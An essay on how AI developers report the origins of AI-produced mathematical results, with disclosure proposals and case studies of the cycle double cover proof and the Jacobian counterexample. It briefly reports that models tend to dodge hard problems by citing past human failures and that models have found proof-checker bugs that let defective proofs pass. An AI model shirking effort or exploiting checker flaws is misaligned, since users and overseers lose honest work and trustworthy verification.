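# How AI developers report the way their models' mathematical and scientific results were obtained

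## Why the origin of a result has to be reported separately from its correctness

Since 2025 the companies that build the largest AI models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have announced that their models solved open problems in mathematics and made findings in the natural sciences. An announcement that a model solved a problem contains two claims, that the result is correct and that the model found it. Outsiders can often check whether the result is correct. Its origin is harder to check because usually only the developer knows which model did the work, what instructions it was given, how much help it had and how many tries it took, so everyone else depends on what the developer chooses to report.

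### What a correct proof leaves open

A counterexample is the simplest case. Suppose someone conjectures that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula gives primes for n = 0 through 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the conjecture is false. Anyone can check that multiplication, and the result is the same whether a model found 40 unaided, a person told it to try 40, or the example came from a textbook in its training data.

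Formal proofs extend this kind of checking to long arguments. They are written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a small trusted program, the kernel, has to accept every Lean proof, and that Lean's developers recommend running independent checkers as well in case the kernel has a bug. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the correctness of such a proof no longer depends on "the reputation or the diligence of its author". For the same reason, a reader cannot tell from a valid Lean file who thought of the argument.

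For example, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The next day the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds, all of which concern correctness: Lean's library states the hypothesis correctly, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and several independent checkers accept it.

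Descriptions of who found the proof vary. The Lean community congratulated Alpöge on "this achievement", while Breitner calls it "an AI-written proof". *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he discovered the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's model. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) adds that Alpöge describes guiding the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. These descriptions may all be true, since a model can write every line of an argument that a person guided. But rerunning the checkers would not show how much guidance there was.

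### From problem statement to published paper

An invented example shows where people can enter the process. Suppose a conjecture says that a certain kind of network with n points never has more than 3n links, and a company reports that its model has proved it. The work might have gone like this:

1. An employee picks the conjecture from a list of 200 open problems because a specialist has told her it looks ripe. That choice already draws on human expertise. The other 199 problems, if the company tried them, belong to the denominator: the number of problems and attempts from which the reported success came.

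2. She writes the prompt, which is the text a model receives at the start of a task or during it, including the problem statement, hints and instructions on method. Hers states the conjecture and adds, "Try removing a point that has few links." The prompt now contains a mathematical idea.

3. She sends it to an internal model, one that the company uses but has not released. Nobody outside can repeat the run.

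4. A harness takes over. This is software around the model that feeds it further prompts, tools and checks without a person typing them. Here it starts fifty attempts, asks a second copy of the model to look for errors in each draft, and sends the errors back for repair. Engineers designed this loop and may have built mathematical advice into it.

5. In each attempt the model writes a chain of thought, its working text before the answer. The company can publish this text raw, summarised or rewritten, or keep it private.

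6. A staff mathematician reads the six drafts that survive and types, "Lemma 2 fails when n = 4. Assume the network is connected." This is human guidance, meaning any input from a person after the first prompt that could affect the result. Asking for a retry counts, and so does choosing which draft to pursue.

7. The repaired draft works. The model translates it into Lean, and a person confirms that the Lean statement means the same as the original conjecture.

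8. Two mathematicians turn the proof into a paper. They shorten it, add references and perhaps notice that it proves something more general.

The transcript is the complete record of what people and software sent to the model and what it sent back. In this case it would cover all fifty attempts and the remark about Lemma 2, but not the specialist's tip or the paper's later improvements, unless those also passed through the model.

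"Our model proved the conjecture" would be a natural headline for this history, and also for one in which the employee pasted in the conjecture alone, once, and received a finished proof. The Lean file could be identical in both cases.

### Who relies on the claim about origin

Mathematicians need to know how a result was obtained to assign credit, and even the people involved can find credit hard to assign. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and several colleagues used Google DeepMind systems on a problem in algebraic geometry. The systems' proof of a simple case was clear enough to give them the idea for the general one. "Who is that idea due to?" Vakil asked in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. The same article describes how Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to settle a question from 1983 about an optimisation method. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs with some useful steps,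 and Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and fed them back in a new prompt. A simplified version took about 12 hours over three days, and the full proof took a few more days. Saying that ChatGPT solved the problem would leave out Ryu's part, which Ryu calls "the role of the verifier".

How a correct proof was found may affect whether it earns prize money. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the institute has not decided whether to pay for one found using AI. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era".

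Forecasters use announced results to estimate what models can do and how fast they are improving. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that before Alpöge's announcement, superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had put a 10% chance on another of Clay's Millennium problems being solved by the end of the year. Afterwards Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". How alarming the proof is depends partly on how much of it came from Alpöge. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports a comparison of Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with Claude and a batch of results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The October results were on lesser problems,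 but they are probably better evidence of what a model does on its own.

Governments face the same difficulty when they decide whether a model needs restrictions. A result that took one prompt is much better evidence of what other users could do with the model than a result that took a leading number theorist months of work with it. The distinction also matters for judging whether AI can speed up AI research, because a process that needs constant expert attention can run only as fast as the experts can work.

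Buyers want to know whether they will get what the announcement describes. They will not if the result came from an internal model, and they may not if it depended on a harness that the company does not sell. One example of a harness's effect comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl reports that five commercial models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced no completely correct solutions in an independent test on the problems. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, then put Gemini 2.5 Pro inside a harness that made it check and revise its own drafts, and solved five of the six problems.

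### The 2025 Olympiad

Students at the IMO work alone with pen and paper, solving three problems in four and a half hours on each of two days. The maximum score is 42, and in 2025 a gold medal required at least 35. On July 19, just after the closing ceremony, OpenAI announced that one of its models had scored 35. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later.

Google DeepMind's account is a blog post, Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). OpenAI's is spread across its researchers' social media posts and a Reuters interview. The commentary *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reprints many of the posts, and TechCentral carried the interview.

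| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Experimental; no release at this level for several months | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think; trusted testers first, then subscribers |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools | No tools and no internet | Natural language throughout; no statement about search or code |
| Hints | No mention of any | General hints and tips on IMO problems, plus access to a collection of good solutions |
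| Selection among attempts | Many lines of reasoning in parallel; no account of how one answer emerged | Explores and combines several possible solutions before answering |
| Grading | Three former IMO medallists, who had to agree | IMO coordinators, by the criteria for students |

Google DeepMind disclosed more about the help its model received, but did not make clear whether the model could consult the collection of solutions during the test or had only trained on it. OpenAI was clearer than Google DeepMind about tool use, though vaguer about selection. Its researcher Noam Brown would not tell Reuters how much computing power was used, saying only that it was "very expensive".

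Neither company seems to have published its prompts at the time. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says the coordinator knew of none. It also mentions that other people had got ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve some of the problems by adding phrases such as "Let's proceed by induction" to the prompt. Induction is a standard method of proof, and knowing that it will work can be a large part of solving an Olympiad problem.

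The grading dealt with correctness only. IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points, but said in a statement quoted by Scientific American that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the computing power, any human involvement and whether the results were reproducible. Luong and Lockhart concede much the same in a note at the end of their post. In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), one of that year's volunteer graders objected to companies calling their results "officially graded" and wanted an arbiter from outside the companies to set and publish the test conditions. The request for an arbiter seems more important than the objection to the label, because a better grading procedure would still not have shown how the models reached their answers.

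Tao made the general argument that same week, in a post that *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reproduces. He asked readers to imagine an Olympiad team whose leader may bend the rules. The leader might give the students days instead of hours, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or allow textbooks, computers and the internet. The six students might work on one problem together while the leader steered them away from dead ends. The leader might submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that could not count on bronze under normal conditions might reliably reach gold under some of these.

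Selection alone can make a team's results look much better than its members' individual abilities. If ten students each have a one-in-five chance of solving a problem independently, and their leader can recognise a correct solution, the chance that the team submits one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the leader withdraws the team whenever all ten fail, the public never sees a failure.

Some of these changes had already happened. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored at silver-medal level after experts translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days. Luong and Lockhart report both facts, so readers can tell that the 2025 result was a bigger advance than seven extra points would suggest. Silent withdrawal is harder to rule out, since OpenAI had not officially entered the 2025 contest and could have kept a poor score to itself. Tao said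 he would not comment on self-reported results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance, and added that he was not singling out any one company.

*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* accepts these objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing one model with another. It argues that nearly all high school students would still score about zero even with most of Tao's concessions, and that AI systems can also run many attempts at once in real use. This is a fair reply to anyone who doubted that the models could do Olympiad mathematics at all, but it doesn't help much in judging how reliably they could do it, at what price, or with how little help, which forecasters and buyers need to know.

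Models have since gone far beyond contest problems. According to Williams, OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026 and the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Such research has no common time limit or rule about outside help, and developers set the conditions themselves, except in a few independent tests such as First Proof.

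## What developers are asked to report

Because developers set the conditions of their own research, mathematicians have tried to define what developers should disclose. Between June and November 2026, mathematicians published a declaration, a set of recommendations to companies and several proposals in research papers. These documents overlap a good deal, but they differ on whether a developer must disclose its prompts, harness and failures.

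### The Leiden Declaration

On June 2, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. They belong to a working group of 16 academics that formed after a conference in Leiden the previous September. The International Mathematical Union, the discipline's main international body, endorsed the declaration, and the declaration's website has listed 4,487 signatories.

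The longest list of recommendations is for individual mathematicians. Authors should include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section that lists the automated tools they used. The working group expected the form of this section to evolve and left its contents open, so an author could comply by naming a model without showing any prompts. The recommendations on credit are more specific. Human authors are responsible for the correctness of the result and for its citations. They should actively look for the sources that made the result possible, and if they cannot attribute an idea satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper.

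The working group also objected to companies announcing results by press release or blog post, often without a research paper or the other information that specialists need. The timing of these announcements suits the market. The group thinks this practice produces simplified stories that exaggerate what the automated tools did and undervalue the human work that made the tools possible. It wants mathematical organisations to insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts only as supplements.

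The declaration's request to industry is that collaborations between mathematicians and companies meet at least the standards it sets for everyone else, and that the people in them be free to speak openly about company policy. This plainly covers a company's staff mathematicians, but it is less clear whether it covers a result that engineers get from a model with no mathematician involved.

### Boldt's case for compulsory prompts

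Axel Boldt, a mathematician at Metropolitan State University in Minnesota, thought such norms left out too much. In August, Boldt (2026) complained in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* that reports of AI results often omit the prompts and the model version, sometimes calling the model only an "internal model", and do not specify any harness used. Boldt wants reports to include the exact prompts and the precise versions of the model and harness.

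The main argument for publishing prompts is that others can learn from them. If companies keep their prompts to themselves, prompting techniques could become secrets, as the method for solving cubic equations was among sixteenth-century mathematicians. Boldt's example of good practice is a two-page prompt that OpenAI published in July with a proof in graph theory. It contained techniques that other mathematicians can copy, such as having some agents check the work of others.

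One difficulty is that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Boldt compares this to chemistry, where chance always plays some part, but researchers still describe their set-up in detail, and others repeat the experiment and compare the outcomes. The comparison works well for models that anyone can use, but less well for internal models. Even for internal models, the prompt would show whether a person had supplied a mathematical idea.

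Boldt would also require formal proofs, because models' proofs often contain subtle mistakes. This would not give certainty, since the formal statement may not match the informal one, and models have found bugs in proof checkers that let defective proofs pass. Finally, Boldt demands an explanation written by a human. Models tend to explain routine steps at length and new ones too briefly, as several referees noticed in the First Proof tests.

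### The medallists' statement and the September recommendations

OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a joint statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026), who signed it, explained that the statement grew out of a week of discussion and that the matter had seemed too urgent for wider consultation. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reported that the statement had over 7,000 signatures within a week.

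The medallists' main complaint, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, is that mathematics exists to advance "conceptual understanding and insight" and the mass production of AI proofs endangers this. According to a Chinese news summary, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they also wrote that hasty announcements had left no time to write up some solutions properly, draw out the new ideas or cite related work, and that this raised serious problems of attribution and plagiarism.

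OpenAI's next announcement led to more specific requests. On September 21, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model had now resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board, but they chose to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Ravi Vakil, who had worked with Google DeepMind's systems, and Timothy Gowers, who had declined to sign the medallists' statement. Hairer (2026), another member, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on their public statements beyond confidentiality.

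The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. On September 29 it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026), with recommendations that it says "a clear plurality" of respondents support. A plurality can be less than half, the respondents were volunteers, and the survey was about OpenAI's situation in particular. The replies therefore show that the recommendations have support beyond the group's nine members, but not that most mathematicians want them.

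AGMAI has separate rules for results that somebody understands and results that nobody understands yet. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the ordinary customs of posting a preprint, submitting the paper to a journal and giving talks about it apply.

If the people who prompted the model do not understand its output, the company should report much more. For each result, it should publish the model's name, the prompts, a chain of thought (a summary is enough), the time taken, the estimated cost and how it came to use AI on that problem. A company that releases many results at once should also report how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve. Solving 100 of 120 attempted problems would suggest a much more capable model than solving 100 of 10,000.

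The remaining requests concern the papers. The company should search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced an idea, even if its model reached the idea independently. It should have a model rewrite each proof in the normal style of a mathematical paper, supply a formal proof as far as possible, and deposit everything in a repository that no AI company controls. It should also help pay for the work of understanding the results.

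This division is a sensible way to ensure that somebody understands the mathematics, but it can leave out information readers need to judge the model. A staff mathematician who guided a model for months and understands the resulting proof could follow the ordinary customs, and AGMAI's account of those customs does not mention prompts, cost or failed attempts. Yet readers need to know more about what the model did when a person contributed more. The Leiden disclosure section would provide some of this information if the author chose to give details in it.

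AGMAI also states that it does not endorse the practice its rules cover. It asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that the wider scientific community cannot use.

### Two schemes from research papers

The most complete list comes from a survey of AI and formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*; Tao is one of its senior authors. They ask researchers to fill in seven fields or mark them as not applicable:

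- the exact problem, and any difference between it and its formal version
- what the checking software checked, and which axioms and trusted components it relied on
- the models, prompts, tools, computing power and stopping rules
- every problem attempted, with failed or excluded branches
- where to find the code, logs and proofs, and what is missing from them
- what people contributed, and who is responsible for the final claim
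- the search for earlier work, the state of expert review and any unresolved objections

Jiang and colleagues also want an archive of the exact prompts, the raw record of the run, the tool outputs and the unsuccessful branches, where this is lawful and practical. Such an archive comes close to a full transcript. They distinguish rebuilding a formal proof from rerunning the process that found it. If a company releases only a Lean file, outsiders can only rebuild the proof. They admit that nobody yet knows whether people can keep such detailed records without making work with experts impractical.

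In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) want authors to describe the role of AI at each stage of research, from formulating the question to finding, verifying and explaining the solution. Their field is information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. For 11 of the 24 entries in their table of recent results, they could not classify how the model had taken part in the solution because the public accounts gave too little detail.

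Tian and Narayanan also want authors to report checks of an argument separately from checks of a computation. Suppose a proof reduces a theorem to 10,000 numerical inequalities, and a computer confirms all of them exactly. The theorem remains in doubt until someone checks the reduction. They found a case like this in a paper by Dimitris Papailiopoulos on the deletion channel, a communication channel that loses some of the bits sent through it. The paper came with code for exact checks, but Papailiopoulos acknowledged not fully understanding the proof, so Tian and Narayanan treat the result as provisional.

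A single paper can need more than one description. In a paper by Mahdavifar and Beirami, AI systems proved one theorem under the authors' high-level direction. The authors themselves chose the constructions and computational questions for an extension of the theorem. Tian and Narayanan therefore classify the two parts separately. The same approach would suit a company paper in which a model found the key lemma and staff mathematicians proved the rest.

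### The merged checklist

The list below combines these requests. A developer can answer each item, mark it as not applicable or say that it is withholding the information.

1. **Result and checking.** The exact statement proved, any difference from the original problem, and who or what checked each part.
2. **Choice of problem.** Who chose the problem, from what list and for what reason.
3. **Model.** Its name, version and settings, and whether outsiders can use it.
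4. **Prompts.** The full text of each one, whether a person typed it or the harness generated it.
5. **Harness and tools.** The version of the harness, the number of agents, access to the internet or code, and the stopping rules.
6. **Human guidance.** Each intervention during the work, including choices among outputs.
7. **Chain of thought and first outputs.** What the developer has released, and whether it is raw, summarised or rewritten.
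8. **Failed attempts.** How many problems the developer tried, how many attempts it made on each and how many failed.
9. **Time and cost.** How long the work took, and how much computing power or money it used.
10. **Earlier work.** How the developer searched the literature, which sources it credits and which questions of credit remain open.
11. **Writing and responsibility.** Who wrote the paper, who understands the proof and who answers for errors.
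12. **Publication record.** Where the material is, what is missing, and how the developer records reviews and corrections.

The table compares the sources on each item. The AGMAI column gives its rules for results that nobody yet understands, and a dash means the source has no specific request.

| Item | Leiden Declaration | Boldt | AGMAI | Jiang and colleagues | Tian and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
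| 1. Result and checking | Formal proof where feasible | Formal proof required | Formal proof as far as possible, with its status | Exact claim and scope of checks | Argument and computation separately |
| 2. Choice of problem | — | — | Yes | Yes | Who formulated it |
| 3. Model | Tools used | Exact version | Name | Identifiers and settings | — |
| 4. Prompts | — | Exact text | Yes | Yes; exact text where practical | — |
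| 5. Harness and tools | Software used | Exact version of harness | — | Yes | Type of workflow |
| 6. Human guidance | — | — | — | Interventions and selection | Human and AI roles |
| 7. Chain of thought and first outputs | — | — | Summary; first outputs encouraged | Raw record where practical | Auditable research record |
| 8. Failed attempts | — | — | Comparable failures, for batches | All targets and failed branches | — |
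| 9. Time and cost | Computing resources | — | Both | Computing and search budgets | — |
| 10. Earlier work | Find and credit it | Explain connections | Cite even ideas found independently | Search methods and priority claims | Where it clarifies the workflow |
| 11. Writing and responsibility | Human authors responsible | Human explanation and responsibility | Conventional write-up | Who wrote it and who is responsible | Who checked and explained it |
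| 12. Publication record | Peer-reviewed venue | — | Independent repository | Versions, omissions and review status | — |

The sources agree most on crediting earlier work and on having people explain or answer for the result, and less on the information needed to judge how much the model did alone. Only AGMAI and Jiang et al. ask developers to report failed attempts. AGMAI asks for "the prompts used" but doesn't mention a harness, so a company could publish the one prompt an employee typed and omit hundreds that its software generated. It also has no separate item for human guidance. Publishing every prompt would show an employee's typed corrections, but not that the employee chose the best of fifty drafts.

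### Who has to follow these rules

None of the five documents binds a company. The Leiden working group acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions, and AGMAI states that it has no decision-making power at any AI company. The other three are proposals in research papers. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) covers an October meeting at Harvard of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. None of its seven top recommendations, which include partnerships with industry, specifies what companies should disclose.

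Journals have more power because they can reject a paper. In November 2023, for example, the *Science* journals announced that authors who use AI tools should disclose the full prompt, the tool and its version. A company that publishes on its own website instead doesn't have to follow such a rule.

On October 6 OpenAI released a large collection of new results and wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations. It published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used and statistics on the problems attempted. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. OpenAI also promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results. The announcement identifies the model only as an "internal frontier model" and does not list prompts among the published material. Readers would need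 the prompts to know whether they contained mathematical hints. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt given to a single agent.

OpenAI disagreed with AGMAI about internal models. It argued that it has to keep testing them on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for those fields, and said it was working to release this model responsibly. This is a reasonable case for testing before release, since a developer that did not test a model on hard problems would know less about what it was releasing. But testing internal models also strengthens the case for detailed reports, because outsiders cannot run their own tests while a model remains internal. A published prompt would at least let them repeat the work once the model came out.

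### Whether the standard is unfair

Boldt argues that authors who use a model should carry a heavier burden of proof than mathematicians who work without AI, who do not have to publish their notes or supply a formal proof. Authors who use a model could fairly question this difference. Boldt's reasons are that they do substantially less work, that journals need protection from large numbers of quickly generated papers, and that disclosure adds to human understanding.

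The argument about effort is weak. Ernest Ryu spent days checking ChatGPT's proofs and Levent Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and mathematicians do not normally demand more from a colleague who finds a proof quickly. A better argument is that journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. That justifies asking for formal proofs and clear explanations, which save referees time, but not for prompts, because a referee can check a proof without them.

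A stronger reason to ask developers for prompts is that experimenters normally describe their methods. A company that announces that its model found a theorem is claiming that the theorem is true, as an ordinary paper would, but it is also reporting the outcome of an experiment. Boldt's comparison with chemistry already suggests this. On this view, developers face the usual standard for experiments, and they could avoid much of it by publishing the theorem without advertising the model.

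The objection is stronger for a mathematician who got one lemma from a chatbot and makes no claim about what the chatbot can do. A sentence naming the model and the lemma should usually be enough. Compulsory formal proofs would also be hard on authors with little money or experience in Lean, while a company whose employee can release 17 million lines of Lean code has less reason not to provide them. AGMAI's version, to formalise as much as possible and state what remains unchecked, seems the better rule for both.

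## Reporting the model, the prompt and the harness

If an announcement reports an experiment, readers need the prompt before any other part of the method, because it can contain anything from the bare question to most of the answer.

### What a prompt can give away

The list below ranks the usual ingredients of a prompt by how much of the solution each can give away, starting with the most.

1. **Suggested techniques.** The right lemma or construction can leave the model with only routine work. The author of *Three-Bit Flows and Cycle Covers. Part I* (2026) wrote a four-stage strategy and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, apply it to open problems in graph theory. Codex carried out the work, but the plan was the author's.
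2. **Relevant papers.** If the main idea is already in print, naming the right paper gives away nearly as much as stating the idea. A model that has to pick the paper out of hundreds has done more of the work itself.
3. **Which answer to aim for.** Someone who would otherwise split their time evenly between proving and disproving a conjecture saves half of it by knowing which is possible. The hint is worth more when experts expect the opposite answer. Mathematicians widely believed the Erdős unit distance conjecture before OpenAI's model disproved it in May 2026, so it matters whether OpenAI asked for a counterexample. As Boldt points out, OpenAI did not publish that prompt.
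4. **Known dead ends.** A warning that an approach fails saves time, and enough warnings can point to the approach that works.
5. **Choice of problem.** A specialist may pick a problem because it looks ripe, or because of a rumour that somebody has just solved it.
6. **Instructions for running agents.** These cover how many copies of the model work at once, what they tell each other and how they check each other's drafts. They need not contain any mathematics.

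Even an instruction near the bottom of this list can decide whether a run succeeds. In *1st August 2026* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison quotes one from Anthropic's work on cryptography: "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The line contains no cryptography, but it may well have changed what Claude looked for. Readers therefore need the whole prompt, including any urging that a mathematician might dismiss.

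### The cycle double cover prompt

The best published example comes from graph theory, where a graph is a set of points joined by edges. A cycle is a path along edges that returns to its starting point without visiting any other point twice. A cycle double cover is a collection of cycles that uses each edge exactly twice. The six square faces of a cube form one, since each edge borders two faces. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split off part of the graph. No cycle can pass through a bridge, so a graph with a bridge cannot have a cycle double cover. In the 1970s several mathematicians conjectured that every graph without a bridge has one.

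In July 2026, OpenAI published a three-page proof, *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture*, and the two-page prompt that led to it, *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*. The proof's statement on AI use and the prompt document's abstract both name the model as GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, although Boldt says that OpenAI did not reveal the version. The statement adds that Codex, running GPT 5.6 Sol, wrote the paper.

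There is similar confusion about the formal proof. OpenAI put a Lean version in a public repository, but its paper doesn't mention a formal proof, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* described full verification as still pending. The reference list of *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (2026) dates both the repository and the paper to July 9, so the formal proof seems to have been part of the original release. Carmesin's *The cycle double cover theorem* confirms that the proof is correct and mentions at least two other Lean versions by outside mathematicians.

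The table goes through the prompt and separates its mathematical content from its instructions on how to search.

| Part of the prompt | What it contains | Mathematical help |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Exact definitions, including awkward cases such as two edges joining the same points | Only a careful version of the question |
| Expected answer | An instruction to assume that a complete proof exists | Rules out looking for a counterexample |
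| Results that do not count | Proofs for special kinds of graph, reductions to other unproved conjectures, computer checks up to a fixed size | Some knowledge of how earlier attempts fell short |
| Approaches to try | Eleven broad headings, including flows, embeddings and structural induction | A little; the eventual proof starts from a flow |
| Management of agents | Up to 64 at once, most of them unaware of the favoured approach, with a register of ideas and rules for blocked routes | A warning about lemmas as hard as the conjecture itself |
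| Error checks | Seven faults to look for, such as a reduction that creates a bridge | Specialist knowledge, but of mistakes |
| Persistence | At least eight hours before returning or giving up | None |
| Web search | Allowed for background and standard theorems, but not for a solution or to find out whether the problem is open | Access to published results |

Comparing the prompt with the proof shows how much of the idea OpenAI supplied. The proof only needs to cover graphs in which three edges meet at every point. It starts from a 1970s theorem that one can label each edge with a three-digit binary string other than 000 so that the three labels at every point add up to 000, digit by digit, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. This labelling is the flow. For example, the labels at one point might be 100, 010 and 110.

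The next step replaces each label with a pair of strings whose sum is that label. In the example, 100 becomes {000, 100}, 010 becomes {100, 110} and 110 becomes {000, 110}. Each string at this point occurs exactly twice. If that holds at every point, then for each of the eight strings, the edges whose pairs contain it form separate cycles. Every edge has two strings, so it lies in exactly two cycles.

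The difficulty is that the two ends of an edge may require different pairs. The proof expresses agreement between the ends as a system of linear equations and shows that it always has a solution.

The prompt contains none of these steps. Its eleven headings include "flow formulations" and "algebraic viewpoints", but it does not mention the three-digit labels, the pairs or the equations. For the central idea, the published prompt is therefore consistent with OpenAI's statement that the proof is "entirely due to" its model.

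Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American (*ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*) that most of the prompt is "scaffolding" to get the model to make enough effort. According to the article, many mathematicians have found that models try to avoid hard problems by citing past human failures. Boldt has no doubt that experts who knew the conjecture's pitfalls wrote the prompt. Each seems right about a different part of the prompt. Its list of errors shows familiarity with the subject and could have stopped the agents from settling for a flawed proof, though it did not tell them how to find a good one.

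OpenAI does not say who wrote the prompt or whether a model helped. The prompt begins with the heading "Current task statement" and later forbids searching for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark". This wording suggests that OpenAI also used the template on other problems.

The prompt also doesn't fully describe what happened in the run. OpenAI asked for at least eight hours of work, but according to The Decoder the model finished in just under one. OpenAI also instructed a lead agent to direct the others. The lead agent's instructions to them would count as prompts too, but OpenAI published only the first prompt. Tian and Narayanan distinguish direct prompting, where a researcher sends a problem and gets back an answer, from harnessed search, where software runs a loop of agents, tools and checks. By their definitions, the proof came from a harnessed search, although a person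 may have typed only one prompt.

Other mathematicians have already reused the prompt. *Graph Puzzles III.1* (Ulyanov, 2026) proves Sabidussi's compatibility conjecture, a related problem about splitting a graph into cycles. Ulyanov credits the proof essentially to GPT 5.6 Pro, after two iterations of a similar prompt "with a help of a couple of additional hints". This supports Boldt's argument that published prompts help other researchers, but the paper's statement on AI use does not describe the hints, which could have been reminders to keep going or could have contained the main idea.

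### The Jacobian counterexample

About ten days after the graph theory proof, a more famous conjecture was disproved, with much less explanation of how it was done. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which take a point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

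On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge posted on X that the conjecture was false and gave this map:

- first coordinate: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second coordinate: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third coordinate: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). One of them is (0, 0, −1/4). Another has x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2, and reversing the signs of its x and y gives the third. Anyone can check this by substitution. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated the same day.

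In the post, Alpöge said much less about how he and the model found the map. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for asking about the problem and "my other close friend fable" for working on it during the World Cup final. Fable was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Alpöge did not include a prompt, and he promised a full write-up later. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Van den Essen (2026), who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, recalls that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example beyond the use of Claude.

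The missing explanation matters because people drew opposite conclusions about how hard the search was. In The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University says there are many polynomials to check, but checking them is "not hard for machines". In the same article, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautions that this was not a one-line prompt, because such a search takes real insight.

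Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives a reason to side with Naskręcki about the insight. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have more than a thousand non-constant terms, all of which must vanish, but each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that such a map is "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". Someone or something must have narrowed the search greatly, and without the prompt, readers could not tell how much of that narrowing Alpöge did.

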